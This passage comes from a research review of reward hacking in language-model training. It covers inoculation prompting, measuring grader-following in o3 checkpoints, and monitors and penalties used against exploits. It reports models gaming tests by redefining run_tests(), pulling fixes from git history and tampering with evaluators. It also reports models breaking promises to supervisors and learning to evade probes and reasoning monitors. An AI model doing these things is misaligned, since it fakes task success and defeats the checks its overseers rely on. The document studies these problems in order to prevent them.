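The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, as did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the original instruction. How often the persona returned varied widely between models trained in the same way. When the inoculation prompt was worded differently, only prompts very similar to it had this effect, so the result shows only what can happen.

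These models learned from fixed examples, many from other sources, rather than from their own attempts. To get closer to reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own obviously false answers to trivia questions. Under the inoculation prompt, it later gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of the open-ended questions, compared with 21.6% when it was trained on another model's answers. Related prompts no longer had any effect. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the inoculation prompt was 3.1% when the training examples included written reasoning, 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same examples, and 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning.

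Both changes make the experiment more like Anthropic's, where models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering. This may partly explain why inoculation worked well there. But Anthropic's tests also left out the inoculation prompt, so the 75% to 90% reduction doesn't show how the models would behave if they encountered something like that prompt in ordinary use.

Later work has tried to predict or narrow the triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) put an invented word in its inoculation prompts and found that every related cue it tested increased misalignment. Negating the prompt or replacing the word with an English synonym often still produced misbehaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a model's internal activity under different prompts. The closer a prompt's activity was to that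 of the inoculation prompt, the more of the suppressed behaviour it brought back. Similarity in activity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did. Developers know which inoculation prompts they used, so they could search for dangerous cues this way before releasing a model.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes changing the training data. Examples that contain the unwanted behaviour get the inoculation prompt, while clean examples get a range of neutral, unrelated and negated prompts. Because some clean examples then contain wording similar to the inoculation prompt, that wording should be less likely to trigger the unwanted behaviour.

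### Changing what a model believes about its grader

None of these experiments directly tests whether a model follows its grader. A model that aims to help users behaves the same as one that aims to please a grader whenever the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

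Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one style of Python code and users who preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The documents never described how AI models responded to these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Suppose the grader prefers a particular style in the first copy's documents, and users prefer it in the second's. If the first copy uses that style 80% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the copies followed users' preferences instead, the second would use the style more often than the first.

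The researchers had to change both preferences at once because, in earlier tests where they changed only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties shared it. A model might then adopt the grader's style because it inferred that users wanted it too.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to that model's weak training, but it could also mean that the method sometimes overstates the grader's influence.

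They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. As training went on, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between two of the other three. The increase in following the grader was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved keeping a promise, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets of tasks.

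In the promise task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its work only by using it. The researchers changed the documents so that the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about whether honesty or finishing the task mattered more. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
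|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In the second row, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one. A developer whose tests all resembled that case would conclude that training had made the model more honest. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

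They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where both had learned to pass by editing the test files. For one style choice on short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, and the style choice was unrelated to it, so at least the gpt-oss model had learned more than how to edit test files. The smaller effect on Kimi is harder to interpret because the documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership, and Kimi comes from another developer.

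The method has several weaknesses. Training on the documents could change more than a model's beliefs, and the models often failed to recall the documents during complex tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the training extensively to get reliable results, so finding no gap in a new model might only mean that the training hadn't worked.

### Does reward become a goal?

These results bear on an older argument about whether a system trained with rewards comes to want reward. In 2022, many people expected highly capable systems to do so. Turner (2022) disagreed in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that a reward strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded action, and that this processing need not have anything to do with reward.

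Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a bin. As the robot does this, its network is presumably processing information about trash and bins, so training strengthens those responses. If the robot later learns that the button delivers the reward, it has no particular reason to press it, because it has never acted for the sake of the button. Selecting robots that earn a high reward doesn't change this, since it equally selects robots that are good at putting trash in bins. Nobody would expect the robot to develop a goal of being near blue walls just because the room had them.

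Højmark and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to encourage reward-seeking, because working out what a grader will score highly is useful under almost any reward. Turner had raised the similar possibility that when a model trains on many different tasks, thoughts about reward could help with all of them, while each specific skill helps with only a few. He expected reward to be at most a secondary motive, but noted that he hadn't analysed systems that begin as pretrained language models.

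A language model has already learned about tests, graders and rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about the grader and then scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning, just as it strengthens the robot's handling of trash. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and then act on that reasoning. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of their written reasoning.

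Models can also take the grader into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which is evidence that the representation helped the model earn rewards.

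The late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, whereas a model that had learned only habits should carry on much as before. But following the grader could itself be a learned habit, and the experiments don't show that the model valued reward for its own sake. Turner counts a system as a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers a reward without the completed task to a completed task without the reward. Neither experiment tested that preference, because the model could switch to the grader's preferred code style without doing worse on the task, and breaking the promise allowed it to finish its work.

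Reward tampering is closer to a direct test of whether a model's main goal is reward. Such a model should alter its reward function whenever it could do so safely, but the model Denison and colleagues trained almost never did. This fits Turner's prediction, though it is evidence about one model from 2024. Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave the question open. Their definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval in itself and one that seeks approval for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its own training.

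### Deliberately hackable training and ordinary training

Many of these experiments use a higher share of bad examples than ordinary training does. A model trained only on insecure code gets no feedback in favour of good behaviour, whereas a developer's full training data usually contains far more good examples than bad ones, which makes obvious misbehaviour less likely. But the mixing experiments suggest that even a small share of bad data can teach a model to misbehave when a cue is present. Dubiński and colleagues saw this with only 5% insecure code.

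The type of bad behaviour probably matters too. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation works less well when a behaviour is strongly associated with malice in the text a model was trained on. Their results fit this. The inoculation prompt brought back the Hitler persona nearly every time, but it produced misaligned answers only 11.6% of the time after GPT-4.1 had trained on its own false trivia answers. They consider reward hacking less inherently harmful than insecure code or a Nazi persona, so their highest rates may overstate the risk from a model that has learned to exploit tests. However, these experiments used different measures, and none used reinforcement learning.

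Anthropic's study used reinforcement learning in a realistic setting, so it is better evidence that exploits can lead to wider misbehaviour in practice. But the models it studied had learned to hack, so the results don't show how much misbehaviour would follow if a model found only an occasional exploit among thousands of honest successes.

Reports of models at work don't settle this either. Infobae's *Anthropic descubrió que su IA Claude hizo trampa a los humanos* (August 2026) described an experiment in which Claude agents researched ways to make AI models safer. Anthropic flagged 39 of 1,601 sessions for suspected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score, while others generated data that closely resembled the test questions. These tricks are quite different from editing a test file, and that variety fits a general habit of cheating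 or an interest in the score. But a capable model could also have worked them out on the spot, without ever having been rewarded for cheating.

The o3 run is the most direct evidence about ordinary training, because OpenAI ran it to improve the model's capabilities, not to study hacking. But it was a single run without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues tested it mostly on short programming tasks. Their explanation for the trend doesn't depend on faulty rewards, because predicting what a grader will reward helps a model earn rewards even when the grader is always right. Fixing every loophole would therefore prevent the exploits, but it might not stop a model from learning to act on those predictions.

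## Changing the signal to prevent exploits

KL penalties and ensembles of reward models can limit exploitation even when nobody knows what a policy might exploit. Developers who suspect a particular exploit can act more directly, either by repairing the task and its checker so that the exploit stops working or by leaving the task alone and changing the reward for any rollout that looks suspicious. Repairs are possible only once someone has found the loophole, and changing the reward relies on a monitor, which is another checker and makes mistakes of its own.

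### Blocking an exploit during a large training run

Alibaba's Qwen team had to close the same kind of loophole more than once while training its coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) explains that many of the training tasks were bugs that programmers on GitHub had already fixed. A project's saved history can contain the later fix, so the team removed the branches, tags and online links that could lead to it. Later in training, the model began reconnecting projects to GitHub or downloading their history.

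The team blocked any command that contained both a repository link and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the policy that the action was prohibited. It kept network access because honest work also requires it, for instance to install packages or read documentation.

The team plotted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, during training with and without this block. Without it, the policy learned to retrieve known fixes as it became more capable, so its score no longer reliably measured its programming ability. With the block, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130, which the team takes as a sign that the policy had learned to work through longer tasks. The team also read transcripts and concluded that the block had effectively eliminated reward hacking. But people reading transcripts can miss exploits they don't expect, and a rule that matches words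 will miss any exploit that doesn't use those words.

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that coding agents in another training run used the same two exploits, searching a project's history and downloading the original source. Its developers disabled Git, the program that keeps the history, and hid the folder where the history is stored. This blocks access to the history more completely, but it also removes a tool that programmers use for legitimate reasons.

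### What better tests cost

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team argues that coding agents can now write plausible solutions more easily than developers can check them. A good checker would be cheap to run at scale, faithful to what the user wants and hard to exploit, but each of the usual options has only two of these properties. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what the user wants. AI judges are cheap and cover more, but they are easier to fool. Human experts are too slow and expensive to judge every rollout.

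Repairing a test can be cheap once someone has found the fault. Gupta and Joshi describe an automatic process that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. In another study, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly accepted code. But there may be many faults to find, since an automated attacker found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled.

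A more thorough checker also slows training. In one study, adding a model to back up a rule-based checker raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points but lengthened training by 25.7%. Using a trusted checker only occasionally adds less time but may not be enough. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step, training no longer stalled permanently, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger.

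The Qwen team also looked for faulty tasks before training. An AI agent opened each task's environment, read files and ran commands, then judged whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Some instructions referred to private Slack conversations, and some tests required the output to reproduce a typo. The agent judged the instructions better than the tests. On a measure that counts both misses and false alarms relative to human verdicts, it scored 91 to 95 out of 100 for clarity and 75 to 81 for whether the tests matched.

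Tasks that the policy never solved were much more likely to be faulty. On such tasks, only an exploit can earn the policy a reward, so removing the faulty ones should also remove some opportunities for hacking to start. Training on the filtered tasks improved scores on two versions of SWE-bench and made little difference on a third, but the team did not measure the effect on hacking.

A different kind of checker can sometimes remove an exploit. When AI judges scored web pages from screenshots and code, the policy learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. The Qwen team tried a judge that opened each page in a browser and scored how it responded as a program clicked buttons and filled in forms. With this judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

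### Closing one loophole can strengthen another

Suppose that six of eight rollouts use one exploit, one uses a rarer exploit and one fails. The seven successful rollouts each get a group-relative advantage of +0.38. If the developer closes the common loophole, the rarer exploit becomes the only success in the group and its advantage rises to +2.65, so training reinforces it seven times as strongly.

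OpenAI's models got around the company's fixes to an internal system within days, but retraining a judge had a more lasting effect in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe. After researchers taught the judge to reject nonsense answers it had accepted before, the average number of wrongly accepted answers per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses recurred. A fresh search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, though the policies had not found a way to exploit these weaknesses during those runs.

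*The Verification Horizon* gives a more detailed record of what a policy tries after developers have closed the obvious loopholes. Qwen-Turbo, one of the team's internal models, passed the tests in 60.0% of all rollouts. The table shows its results when it tried four kinds of shortcut:

| Behaviour | Share of all rollouts | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
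| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The team concludes that its repairs had reduced the benefit of several known loopholes, leaving active searches for the solution as the harder problem. But a policy may tamper with the evaluation mainly when it is failing. If tampering raised the pass rate on very hard tasks from 10% to 41.5%, training would still reinforce it, because the group-relative method compares rollouts on the same task. The table compares rollouts across different tasks, so it can't rule this out. The frequent searches of project histories also match what Gui saw in finished models.

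*The Verification Horizon* says developers need to keep improving a checker as the policy improves. The evidence supports this better than the paper's stronger claim that reward hacking is an inevitable result of prolonged training on an imperfect reward. The paper cites Skalse and colleagues in support of the stronger claim, but their theorem doesn't show that training will find an exploit. The incomplete Python tests that did little harm over 800 steps are a counterexample, at least for training of that length.

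### Penalising or discarding a suspicious rollout

When a monitor flags a rollout, the developer can subtract a penalty from its reward. The alternative is to discard the rollout, leaving it out of both the group's average and the update. Take a group of eight in which two answers are honest and correct, one passes by using an exploit and five are wrong. The checker gives the first three a reward of 1 and the others 0. With a penalty of 1, the advantages are:

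| Monitor's action | Honest answer A | Honest answer B | Exploit | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Penalises the exploit | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Discards the exploit | +1.58 | +1.58 | – | −0.63 |
| Penalises the exploit and B | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Discards the exploit and B | +2.24 | – | – | −0.45 |

A penalty of 1 makes training treat the exploit as a wrong answer, while a penalty of 2 would lower its advantage to −1.88. Discarding the exploit stops training from reinforcing it but doesn't discourage it. In the last two rows, the monitor also flags an honest answer by mistake. The penalty makes training discourage this correct answer as much as the exploit, whereas discarding the answer only means that the model doesn't learn from it.

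The Qwen team used penalties in its monitored training of Qwen-Turbo. The monitor looked through each rollout's commands, network use and edits for patterns such as opening the original fix. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer examined recent rollouts for new tricks and added recurring ones to the list. Averages over three versions of SWE-bench show the effect:

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
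|---|---|---|
| Passed without being flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed but flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total pass rate would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. However, the same monitor set the penalties and decided which passes to flag, so the 0.6% includes only exploits that it could still recognise, and any it missed counted as honest successes. The 40.2% may also underestimate the unmonitored model's ability, because the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks for which it looked up the fix.

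### A controlled test with ten runs per setting

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) could check for exploits independently of their monitors. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 992 programming problems, which it initially solved in about 20% of attempts. The instructions said that a function called run_tests() would check the answer. If the model defined its own function with that name, the model's version replaced the real one.

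Each setting had ten runs of 400 steps with different random seeds. The researchers counted a run as hacking if exploits outnumbered correct answers or if the model's answers became useless. Without a monitor, all ten runs hacked.

The researchers tested two realistic monitors. The first was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and they had trained it on examples of deception from other tasks. The second was an AI judge, the much larger Qwen3 235B. On answers collected beforehand, the probe was right 76% of the time and the judge 86%. When the researchers used either monitor to apply penalties, the model still hacked in most runs. Compared with before training, the model trained with the judge solved slightly more of the test problems (12.7%), and the model trained with the probe solved slightly fewer.

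For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly reversing 10%, 30% or 50% of the correct verdicts. The simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time did at least as well as the real ones at preventing hacking and preserving performance. The researchers conclude that whether a policy can exploit a monitor's errors matters more than how accurate the monitor is before training.

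Accuracy also hides the difference between missed exploits and false alarms. A passing answer earned 3.5 points, including 0.5 for code that ran, and a flagged answer lost 3. With the 90% monitor, an exploit therefore earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3, or 0.8, on average. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3, or 1.25. The same calculation for the other monitors gives:

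| Monitor | Exploits caught | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for an exploit | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| AI judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The judge missed a third of exploits before the policy had learned anything about the judge, so cheating already earned about as much reward as honest work. With the probe, cheating earned more. Missed exploits may therefore explain part of the real monitors' failure. But by this calculation, the simulated 70% monitor should have done worse than the judge. It didn't, which supports the researchers' emphasis on random errors.

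Even when the verdicts were perfect and the researchers discarded every successful exploit, the model still hacked in four of the ten runs. Some of the remaining answers both solved the problem and replaced the tests. Training rewarded these answers as correct, which made the model more likely to replace the tests on problems it couldn't solve.

Very strong penalties caused a different problem, because they could reward a useless answer just for going unflagged. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and the monitor flags seven of them. The unflagged answer gets an advantage of +2.65, even if it is a line of code that makes no attempt at the problem. The model ended up giving useless answers in 40% of the runs with the strongest probe penalties, where the penalty also rose with how suspicious the monitor rated an answer.

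Changing the training problems reduced hacking without a monitor. Only 60% of runs hacked when the model could initially solve 49% of the problems, and doubling the length of training barely changed that rate. SimHack's question order may work for a similar reason, since both methods can make honest successes more common relative to exploits.

Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems with more sensitive monitors in two other settings. In one, a model answering medical questions earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. The improved probe had flagged 48% of honest answers in an earlier test, but the researchers discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. Hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, while task performance fell by only 1.2.

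In the other setting, the reward for writing detailed biographies encouraged the model to invent facts. A stronger and more sensitive judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, but the best probe reduced it by only 9. For these settings, the researchers chose the monitors' sensitivity using labelled examples from the same tasks, which a developer facing an unknown exploit would not have.

### Concealment and monitors kept in reserve

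According to Wong and colleagues, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that when a monitor reads a model's written reasoning and the model is penalised for reward hacking, it can learn to conceal the hacking rather than stop. Wong and colleagues also cite later work suggesting that a monitor that sees only final outputs can have a similar effect, so hiding the reasoning from the monitor may not be enough.

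Their own model wrote no reasoning, but it still learned to evade monitors. Training against the probe changed the model's internal activity, so the probe became less likely to flag the same text. Larger penalties prevented more hacking but also changed this activity more. Discarding flagged rollouts avoided the change, although in some runs the model still hacked in ways the probe had missed from the start.

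In one run, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of answers at first. The model never hacked and the alarms gradually stopped, so the training record looked like a success. But when the researchers then tested the probe on known exploits, its detection rate had fallen from 89% to 48%.

One response is to train against some monitors and keep others out of the reward as an independent test. In three runs, Wong and colleagues found that the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges kept out of the reward fell by 30% to 34%. The estimates are uncertain, but the held-out judges evidently shared some of the first judge's weaknesses, so they were not a fully independent test.

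A reserved monitor is more useful if it relies on different evidence from the training signal, such as an untouched set of tests or a person's review of what the agent did. Developers also have to limit how they use it, because if they keep changing the training until the monitor flags nothing, they are selecting for models that pass it. Choosing among a few runs exerts much less pressure than hundreds of training updates, but the monitor still becomes a weaker test each time.

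### Large training runs and small models

Companies have already used several of these remedies to train large or internal models. The Qwen team blocked the GitHub exploit in an 80-billion-parameter model, used its monitor and task filter with Qwen-Turbo, and included the browser-based judge in the full training of Qwen-Max. Anthropic uses inoculation prompting to train Claude.

Most of the evidence for discarding rollouts, using probes during training and choosing easier problems comes from Wong and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model. Another method reduces the advantage of rollouts whose internal activity resembles the model's activity when it takes a shortcut. According to Gupta and Joshi, this method lowered the hacking rate of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised its success rate from 1.2% to 12.0%. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested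 a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

Large runs are closer to the conditions developers face, but repeating them is expensive. The Qwen team's main result seems to come from one run with the monitor and one without, while Wong and colleagues found that the same remedy worked with some random seeds and failed with others. It is also unclear how Wong and colleagues' findings would change with size. Among the judges they tested, the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training, and the model trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems. But a developer training a frontier model may not have a judge much more capable than the policy.
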